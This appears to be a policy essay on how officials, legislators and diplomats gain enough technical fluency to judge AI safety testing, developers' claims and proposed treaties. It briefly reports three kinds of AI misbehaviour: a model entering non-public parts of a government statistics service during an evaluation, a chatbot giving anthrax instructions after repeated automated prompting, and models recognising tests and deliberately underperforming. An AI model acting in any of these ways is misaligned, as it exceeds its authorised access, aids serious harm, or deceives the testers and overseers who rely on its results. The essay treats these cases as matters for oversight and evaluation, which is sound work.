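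Fall had previously managed research at the Office of Naval Research, the Energy Department and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. This is valuable experience for a director, but it is closer to referred expertise than to experience of testing AI models. The head of an AI testing center doesn't need to run tests if they stay long enough to learn which staff to trust. Three months is not long enough, and an acting director who also has a whole agency to run will have little time to learn this.

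Like UK AISI, the center depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

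By August the center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. This may hurt recruitment as well as oversight. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and UK AISI advertises the chance to publish as one of the job's attractions. A researcher choosing between the two would have to consider that colleagues might never see their work at CAISI.

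### Should CAISSI report to the White House?

In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

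Supporters argue that working closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the center's leadership closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This argument is reasonable because CAISSI has a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, and test results are of little use if they reach decision-makers a month late.

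Critics worry that the administration could politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that someone could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

Closeness to political leaders does not prove that a testing body has lost its independence. UK AISI boasts of its direct lines to the Prime Minister's office, and Leung worked for both the institute and that office for a time. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, but it publishes enough for outside specialists to criticise its methods, and they widely cited its findings on Mythos. CAISI has stopped publishing, so an outsider could not tell whether a political appointee had softened a finding.

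The center had stopped publishing by August, before the reported move, so the move can't be the cause. Kratsios and Cairncross may have influenced the decision to stop if they were already helping to manage the center, but nothing made public shows this. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one because there may be no record of who asked for a change. If the center resumed publishing its results on a fixed timetable, whom its staff reported to would matter much less, since researchers elsewhere could test the same models and compare results.

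### What the EU AI Office can enforce, and with whom

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), developers must tell the Office when they expect a model in training to cross the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models, require developers to correct a breach, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, but not the separate duties of developers of general-purpose models. The same reform made the Office responsible for overseeing systems that a developer builds on its own model, a job that previously fell mainly to national authorities. If a company physically resists, the Commission must still rely on national authorities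 to use force.

The Office relies heavily on what developers write about themselves. Under a voluntary code of practice, which Meta has refused to sign, developers of the riskiest models submit a framework for managing risks and then a report on each model, with its test results. The code lets developers choose safeguards they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art" if they justify the choice. A lawyer can check that a report has arrived and covers the required headings, but judging whether the justification is sound takes someone who knows how such tests fail.

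In late 2025 the Office had 125 staff against a goal of 140. They include lawyers, economists, policy analysts and administrators across six units, including one for robotics and one for "AI for Societal Good". The independent experts who led the drafting of the code proposed 100 people for the AI safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the whole Act. Gardhouse and colleagues blame vacancies, including some in leadership posts, on the Commission's rigid employment rules, slow procedures and pressure to balance recruits among member states. The member states are also competing for the same people, and Germany has proposed 100 staff for its own authority.

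Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the Office with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. They doubt that the Office can cover the full range of risks from agents, because METR has 30 staff and works almost entirely on those risks. The comparison is slightly unfair, because METR invents new testing methods and a regulator can borrow them. But the Office still needs people who can tell whether a borrowed method suits the model they are testing. It also needs computing power, and the Act gives no clear guidance on how to get it. UK AISI has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers. Running sensitive tests on a commercial cloud could be a security risk.

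### The pay gap

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay at the EU AI Office, UK AISI, METR and four AI companies. The figures are in US dollars per year and exclude shares.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy roles | Legal roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, Brussels | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI, London | $126,000–175,000 | $49,000–74,000 | $58,000–101,000 |
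| METR | $200,000–340,000 | not given | not given |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, European offices | $241,000–422,000, some above $724,000 | about $199,000–290,000 | about $199,000–290,000 |

The lowest-paid senior technical job at UK AISI pays more than the highest-paid one at the EU AI Office. METR's lowest technical salary is higher than UK AISI's highest in this comparison, and AI companies pay even more.

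The table's figures for the Office are official Commission salary grades, and those for UK AISI come from published pay bands and adverts. The company figures are averages from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, filtered for offices mainly in London, Dublin and Munich. The New York Times converts UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 to about $195,000, well above the $175,000 in the table, so the table may leave out the top level or use older pay bands or a different exchange rate. Commission staff also pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels receive an expatriation allowance, so their take-home pay compares better than the table suggests. But employees of AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares.

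These corrections would not change the order of the table. They suggest that the Commission should not try to match the companies' pay. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that it can't, but they criticize it for not matching other public bodies. The obvious remedy would be a technical allowance like Britain's, which raises pay for a small group without changing the scale for everyone else.

### Hiring testers by contract

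An office that can't recruit testers might pay outsiders instead. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can also send the EU's AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about an EU-wide risk.

The supply of suitable contractors is small. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched the CVs of people at 403 consultancies that offered machine-learning services. They estimated that roughly 1,100 of about 3.27 million employees, or about one in 2,900, were capable of technical machine-learning research, with an 80 per cent interval from about 250 to 3,200. The method was badly wrong for some other companies. It found only nine such researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, an error they attributed to settings they had tuned for consultancies.

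They also tested firms directly. Of the 97 they approached, 20 applied and eight did a three-day trial, which involved adding to an existing code base a method for making a model forget chosen data. The firms charged between nothing and $350 an hour. Three of the eight did very well, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed, so a buyer has to be able to tell good firms from bad ones. Even the strongest firms preferred a senior researcher on the client's side to specify the outcome and direct the work. A regulator therefore needs some contributory expertise of its own to write the contract and judge the results.

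### How test results reach ministers

The tasks in UK AISI's June advert for researchers include "translating technical findings into actionable insights" for British officials and international partners. The institute's policy specialists work alongside its testers, so they are probably better placed than anyone else in government to become fluent in AI testing.

But the table shows that the institute pays its policy staff $49,000 to $74,000, less than half of what it pays senior researchers. Developers pay policy staff in Europe about $199,000 or more, and they would want an official who has learned to explain safety tests in plain English. The institute could lose these officials more easily than its scientists, and the technical allowance does nothing to keep them.

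On 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors set out their concerns about the pace of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day, Burnham quoted them to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement.

The evidence included the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Task length grows about 2.8 times in a year at the eight-month rate and about 5.3 times at a five-month rate. An official who understands machine learning could ask the testers which tasks they used, how often a model had to succeed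 and how many models set the trend, and the testers could answer because they ran the tests.

The directors' main conclusion went well beyond cyber tasks. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham included their doubt when he read this out in Parliament, but he also said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", which sounds much more certain.

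Burnham added that Britain had recorded more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This count is weaker evidence than the doubling time because it depends on whether victims and investigators notice that an attacker used AI. They may look harder for it after a serious incident, such as that month's attack on the work and pensions ministry. An official who knows how both figures were produced would give the doubling time more weight, but other listeners will probably remember the attacks because they are easier to picture.

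It isn't clear whether Burnham could have told the difference unaided. The directors had stated their uncertainty in a sentence he could read aloud, which is good practice but doesn't show how he would have handled an overconfident letter. Most ministers know as little about AI testing as the outsiders in Collins's 2015 test knew about physics. They need an adviser who can ask the testers hard questions before the letter goes out, and Leung's old job as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI was well suited to this. When she stepped back, the government said only that it would appoint a successor in due course.

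Developers also speak to the Prime Minister directly. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. A minister who hears from both developers and the government's testers in one weekend can at least notice where they disagree.

Legislators often have to wait longer. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet UK AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne 2026), the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away for the party conferences. The institute is small, has many demands on its time, and does not work mainly on employment. But the committee had no quick way to question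 the government's own specialists, while a company with a product to sell would probably have found a date within a week. The institute could hold regular private sessions for the staff of interested committees, where a tester explains one recent result and what might be wrong with it.

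## Where do diplomats get technical advice on AI?

Diplomats negotiating over AI often have to weigh findings from another country's testers about models built by companies in a third country, whereas a minister can ask the government's own testers to explain a finding. International talks on AI multiplied in 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva in July. The United States and China agreed in September to set up their own dialogue, and Britain wants an agreement on AI safety when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

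### What a limit would measure

A draft treaty gives a good idea of what negotiators would have to understand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to build AI much smarter than people. It proposes to limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic that chips perform. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone.

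These numbers measure how much work the chips do, which is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the limit low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025, took roughly four and five times the upper limit, respectively.

The limit also weakens with time, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same computation. If new methods halved the computation needed to train a given model each year, then three years after signing, a developer could legally train a model that would have taken eight times the limit at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well. A negotiator who didn't know this might agree to the limit but drop the research clause as a concession, leaving a treaty that would lose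 most of its force within a few years.

### Whether anyone could check

Computation is well suited to limits because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the draft treaty, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and let inspectors monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

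If 16 chips each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, together they would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so cheating on that scale would be very slow. But they would pass the lower limit in about a week, so inspectors who visit only the monitored sites would miss many of the runs that the treaty requires developers to declare. Diplomats need someone in the delegation to do this calculation for them before they accept the number 16.

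Other parts are harder to check. The same chips train new models and run finished ones, and inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to tell which was happening. Governments would depend partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, so a delegation would also need advice on what its own companies would lose by letting inspectors in.

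### Words that delegations use differently

In September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both names, which refer to the same talks. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term.

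Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A ban on developing superintelligence would leave most current products alone under this meaning, but would stop the whole industry under the White House's. When the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

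The term "incident" is also troublesome. The US and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither has said publicly what counts as one or who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. This was probably not an incident if the term requires measurable harm, but it clearly was if the term covers a model going somewhere its developer had no permission to send it. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

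A vague term can also help diplomats, because each side can sign the agreement and keep its own interpretation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approved the rules a year earlier. Here, a technical adviser mainly helps by telling the negotiator which interpretation a given weapon system would already satisfy.

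### Who does the talking

The speakers at these meetings are mostly officials. At the Geneva dialogue, a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States, and the head of the European Commission's digital department spoke for the EU. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the agenda for the talks with China. He expects the two countries to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange will be of little use unless people who test models take part.

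When a delegation brings technical staff, the diplomat relies on them during the formal sessions, where each side reads out positions that its capital has approved. Any technical fluency the diplomat gains comes from the weeks of preparation, when the diplomat can ask the staff basic questions without the other side listening.

Some foreign ministries also have a science adviser. The US State Department created the post in 2000 and has long hosted technical fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. One adviser may have to cover everything from fisheries to satellites, so on AI the adviser mostly draws on experience in another field and is valuable for knowing whom to call. A fellow who works among diplomats for a year can teach them better, since they can talk every day, but only if the fellow's field is close to machine learning.

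Training courses reach more people. DiploFoundation, which the governments of Malta and Switzerland set up in 2002, teaches AI to diplomats online. Like the courses for congressional staff, these give diplomats vocabulary but little fluency, because the lecturer does most of the talking. Unlike legislators' aides, diplomats also move to a new post every few years, well before a few hours a week with researchers could make them fluent. A ministry that wants negotiators fluent in AI will have to keep some diplomats in the job for much longer than usual.

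Testers talk to each other through the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024. China was not a founding member. Members agreed to share research findings, results of their own tests and ways of interpreting them, "as appropriate". In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same kinds of test on one of Meta's models to see how far differences in method affected the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. Joint tests immerse participants in the technical work, and a policy official who sat in on one would learn which results the testers distrust, but diplomats usually see only the summary.

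Diplomats from countries without their own AI developers also see less of what the best-informed members of the international network of AI safety institutes know. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the two institutes' information by the risk of sharing it. Testing standards, definitions of an incident and lessons about running an institute could go to every member. Detailed test methods need case-by-case decisions, because they can show an attacker how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. Results of tests done before a model's release should stay out of the network by default, since leaks could help competitors and make companies stop cooperating. These rules are sensible, but a negotiator from such a country would learn how the British test a model and might not learn the results until the model was released.

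Diplomats from any country can read shared scientific reports on AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Bengio also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report. Reading the panel's report without joining the scientists' discussions can't make diplomats fluent in the subject, but it can stop two delegations from arguing over basic facts. Yearly reports also go out of date quickly. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, so it grows to between three and eight times as long from one report to the next.

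Heads of government increasingly hear from AI companies directly. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed regulation over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. A leader may leave such a meeting more confident about the subject than the officials who have to negotiate the text.

### Geneva, 1958

Diplomats have handed a technical question to scientists before. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, but Western governments would not agree to one unless they could detect violations. Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed to let scientists first study whether that was possible. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western side, whose scientists had instructions to stay out of politics. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the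 Eastern side, which included an experienced Soviet diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

The experts agreed on many points, including that a nuclear explosion can be detected from its sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signal and the tremor it sends through the ground. They designed a system of 160 to 170 control posts on land, about ten ships, and aircraft to collect air samples. They judged that it would have a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT.

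Underground tests were difficult to identify because small earthquakes look similar on a seismograph. The experts hoped to tell them apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. Even so, they estimated that each year they could not confidently distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion from tests, so someone would have to inspect the sites. The experts did not settle how many visits to allow, who could order one, or which nationalities would staff the posts.

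The number of posts was a compromise. Western scientists had calculated that catching underground tests down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts, and the Soviet side had proposed about 100. Both sides accepted about 170, which meant giving up on reliably identifying the smallest underground tests. The scientists could use seismology to work out what each number of posts would detect, but how small a secret test a country can tolerate is a political question, which Collins and his colleagues would leave to politicians.

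The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban, and talks opened on 31 October. Meanwhile, new American underground tests in Nevada showed that first movements were harder to read than the experts had assumed and that more earthquakes would be mistaken for tests. When the US delegation presented this in January 1959, Soviet negotiators refused to reopen a report that both sides had accepted. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that setting off a test in a huge cavity could weaken the tremor by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, who had to explain this to the Soviet scientists, later wrote that it had embarrassed him because it implied that the Soviet government would cheat on a massive scale. A second group of experts met that winter, but the two sides ended up writing separate reports.

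The experts had based their estimates for underground tests on a single American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. A diplomat who knew the subject could have asked how many underground explosions the estimates were based on, and insisted on a clause for revising them. Without that clause, the Soviet side could treat a provisional estimate as a promise, and the Americans looked as if they were inventing reasons to back out.

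By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered at most three. They gave up on the issue and that August signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they didn't need inspectors. Underground tests stayed legal because the technical findings on them were still disputed after nearly five years of argument.

### Where the comparison fails

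A nuclear test produces a tremor or a cloud of debris that others can detect. Training a model takes months of calculation inside a building that looks like any other data centre, and the clearest outward sign is its electricity use. A test's yield in kilotons is also direct evidence about the weapon, whereas the number of calculations used in training, measured in FLOP, becomes a poorer guide to a model as methods improve. A limit on computation would therefore become harder to enforce as algorithms improved, whereas test bans eventually became easier to check because seismographs improved.

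The scientists of 1958 also mostly came from the governments' own laboratories or advised their weapons programmes, so each delegation had its own expertise. Companies now have the best knowledge of AI training, and they keep it even from Britain's testers. If the United States and China held a conference of experts on AI, each would probably have to invite company staff, who would have the most to lose from a strict answer.

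The 1958 experience still seems a fair warning about thresholds. Negotiators will be tempted to choose a limit both sides can accept and then describe it as a technical finding.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

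Technical advice would come mainly from UK AISI. Burnham said it would publish details of forthcoming international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and he offered its expertise to other countries and to companies. Britain's announcement doesn't explain how that offer would work, for instance whether British testers would train foreign officials, join their delegations or send them results.

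The institute has already given negotiators one useful piece of advice, that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Its directors wrote this in their letter to Burnham the day before, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). States can adopt the first guardrail as an aim, but no inspector could certify today that a developer had met it. The second needs the definition of an incident that Washington and Beijing have yet to publish. The third is easier to make an obligation, because the institutes already test models when companies let them.

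A country with no testers of its own would rely for technical advice on Britain, which chairs the negotiations. Britain would have reason to help, but it also has its own position to defend. In the 1958 talks on detecting nuclear tests, each side could at least ask its own seismologists. A country without testers would do better to have one or two officials sit in on the network's joint tests, where they could hear testers from several governments disagree.

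Politics may narrow the Compact before any of this matters. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain's first task in the G20 will be to get agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Standards are a shrewd place to start, because countries can adopt them without founding a new body. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, so other delegations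 may ask why they should accept standards that don't yet bind developers in London. If the institute publishes a numerical threshold, it should also publish the evidence behind it and a date for revising it.

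## Which claims by AI developers can a fluent official judge?

Publishing the evidence behind a threshold helps only if the officials who read it can judge it. The same is true of developers' claims in safety reports, launch announcements and interviews. An official can check some of these claims with careful reading and school mathematics. Others need someone who can run a test or inspect the company's records, and a few can't be settled until researchers learn more.

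| What the claim turns on | Example | What it takes to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and consistency | Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up from AI in October 2026, and in November its chief called AI's help a major factor in its gains | Careful reading, the field's vocabulary and a chance to ask follow-up questions |
| Statistical strength | AI models can now do 27-hour tasks | School mathematics, and someone who knows how the testers collected the data |
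| Whether a test was well run | Tests of how far Google's Gemini 4 Argon could help someone make a biological weapon | Experience of running such tests, and ideally a chance to repeat them |
| Facts inside the company | People still steer or contribute to 88 per cent of DeepMind's code changes | Access to records and staff, by consent or by law |
| Questions researchers dispute | AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed | Nobody can settle it yet, but an official can learn who disagrees and why |
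| How much risk is acceptable | The risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable | Political authority, and a statement of how likely and how bad the harm would be |

A developer can make several of these claims in one sentence. A company that says its tests show an acceptable level of risk is claiming that it ran the tests properly, that the results support the conclusion, and that the public should accept the remaining risk. Its engineers know more than any official about how the tests went, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

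### Do both statements mean the same thing?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), although some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

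On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind. He described *recursive self-improvement* as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that AI systems help researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and debug the successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own, though the term can suggest a machine that rewrites itself without human help.

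Both statements could be true. Suppose that coding takes up a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and that AI makes coding ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 82, because the other 80 days of planning, training runs and analysis would not change. The programmers would feel that AI had transformed their work. A safety team that measured the whole project would find it 22 per cent faster, and might reasonably decide that this was not significant.

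The explanations of Argon's score are harder to reconcile. In October the company credited computing power and organisation, but in November its chief credited AI with much of the recent gains. He may have had later models in mind, since Argon was only one of four versions of Gemini 4 that Google released between 13 October and 18 November. The company's incentives may also have differed. A developer that finds AI is greatly speeding up its research may have to promise stricter safeguards, while the same finding makes its products look impressive in a newspaper interview. That is a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't show that either statement is wrong.

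An aide preparing for a meeting with the company could write down these:

1. When your October report refers to "end-to-end acceleration" and Mr Kavukcuoglu refers to "recursive self-improvement", do you mean the same thing? If not, what is the difference?
2. Which models did he have in mind, and did the October assessment cover them?
3. How large a speed-up would you have called significant, and did you choose that figure before you looked at the data?
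4. You put Argon's above-trend score down to computing power and organisation. How much of it do you now put down to AI's help, and what have you measured since October?
5. How long would Gemini 4 have taken without AI's help, and how do you know?
6. If you repeated the October assessment today, would you reach the same finding? Would a different one oblige you to add any safeguards?

Anyone with both texts could ask whether the two terms mean the same thing. It takes some fluency to ask how long the work would have taken without AI, and more to weigh the answer. DeepMind did not also build Gemini 4 without AI, so it has to estimate. It might point to the steady rise of its index as evidence that AI has made little difference. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so AI could have contributed a lot even though the index rose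 steadily. An aide who has spent time with researchers has probably heard one of them make this argument and can raise it with the company.

DeepMind may answer that the two terms differ and that both statements are therefore true. Even then, the aide can ask it to define both terms in its next safety report, so that the next interview is easier to compare with the report.

### What 300 clean trials show

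Suppose a developer tells a committee that its model refused all 300 requests for help with a cyberattack. The model's failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails will often get through a short test without failing, just as a die can go ten rolls without showing a six.

If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, a model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of producing the developer's 300 clean results. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. For a test with no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this bound. Three thousand clean trials would lower it to 0.1 per cent, and showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take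 about three million clean trials.

Whether 1 per cent matters depends on how many people use the model. At a million such requests a year, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is.

An aide can do this calculation by hand, and it leads to better questions than a general worry about whether the sample was big enough. The most useful question is whether the trials were independent. If the developer wrote 30 requests and sent each of them ten times, it has 300 results but perhaps little more information than 30 trials would give, in which case the shortcut gives a bound of about 10 per cent. Another question is how many rounds of testing came before the one with no failures. Developers rightly fix the faults they find, but if they then repeat the same requests, a perfect score shows mainly that the fixes worked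 on those requests.

The 300 trials also cover only the kind of request that the developer tried. The chatbot that explained to Britain's testers how to make anthrax did so after thousands of automated requests. It had refused every direct request, so it would have had a perfect score on a test made up only of those.

### Half the time

Developers and journalists now often describe a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A minister may well hear only that "AI can do 27 hours of work on its own", without the success rate or the kind of task.

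Half the time is a modest standard. To see what a stricter one would give, one needs to know how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A common kind of curve for this is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success declines. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* is 1 and P is one half, whatever the value of *b*. For 80 per cent success, (*t*/*h*)ᵇ has to equal 0.25. If *b* is 1, the task can then be no longer than a quarter of 27 hours, which is 6.75 hours.

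The value of *b* here is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Steepness (*b*) | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 hours | 1 hour 41 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 27 hours | 6 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours |
| 2 | 27 hours | 13 hours 30 minutes | 9 hours |

Three models with the same headline figure could therefore perform very differently at work. An aide doesn't need to fit the curve and can ask the company for its model's horizon at 80 per cent as well as at 50. A company that has the data can answer in a few minutes.

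A sceptical official could read too much into this, because METR also found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues and the curve keeps its shape, the 6.75-hour figure will reach 27 hours in a little over seven months. An official who used the current figure to dismiss a developer's claim this winter would then have to withdraw that objection by next summer.

A model that succeeds half the time may be very useful if a person can check its work quickly and ask for another attempt. It may also be useful to a hacker, who needs to get in only once. Ten independent attempts at even odds would succeed at least once more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In practice the chance is lower, because a model that fails at a task may well fail again for the same reason. Whether 50 per cent or 80 per cent is the right figure to quote depends on whether the official is concerned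 with reliable work or with misuse.

### When the outsider corrects the specialists

Collins once went beyond asking questions about statistics and tried to work out for himself some principles of data analysis in gravitational-wave physics. His conclusions led to a heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided. Collins had much more contact with the physicists than any aide will have with machine-learning researchers.

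His argument with Barish had gone better, probably because he was pressing an objection that a LIGO scientist had already made, whereas in the dispute over data analysis he was trying to come up with his own. Fluent people seem to be good at raising a specialist's doubt when nobody else in the room has, and less good at coming up with new doubts. This is a single episode, judged by Collins and his co-author, so it can't show that outsiders never find real mistakes. Crystal Grant, the geneticist who questioned a health agency's figures from a senator's office, did find some, but her doctorate had trained her to look for them.

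An aide who has just learned to divide three by the number of trials may also become overconfident. It is safest to use the calculation to ask a question. If the aide asks whether the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, the engineer may reply that the testers chose the 300 hardest requests they could find, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. An aide who instead announced that the company had miscalculated would have missed this good answer.

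### Was the test any good?

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the test measured the wrong thing. A model may score low on a test of a dangerous skill because it lacks the skill, or because the testers failed to draw it out, for instance by not giving the model the tools a determined user would give it. The model may also have recognised the test and held back.

DeepMind's safety report describes how testers tried to draw abilities out of Argon, a step they call *elicitation*. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The cybersecurity chapter has a section on elicitation, but no section with that heading. DeepMind may cover the subject elsewhere, for example in its general assessment of the model's alignment, or may have had less cause to worry about it in cyber tests. An aide who knows why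 a model might deliberately underperform would ask about the missing section, but one who doesn't would see no reason to ask.

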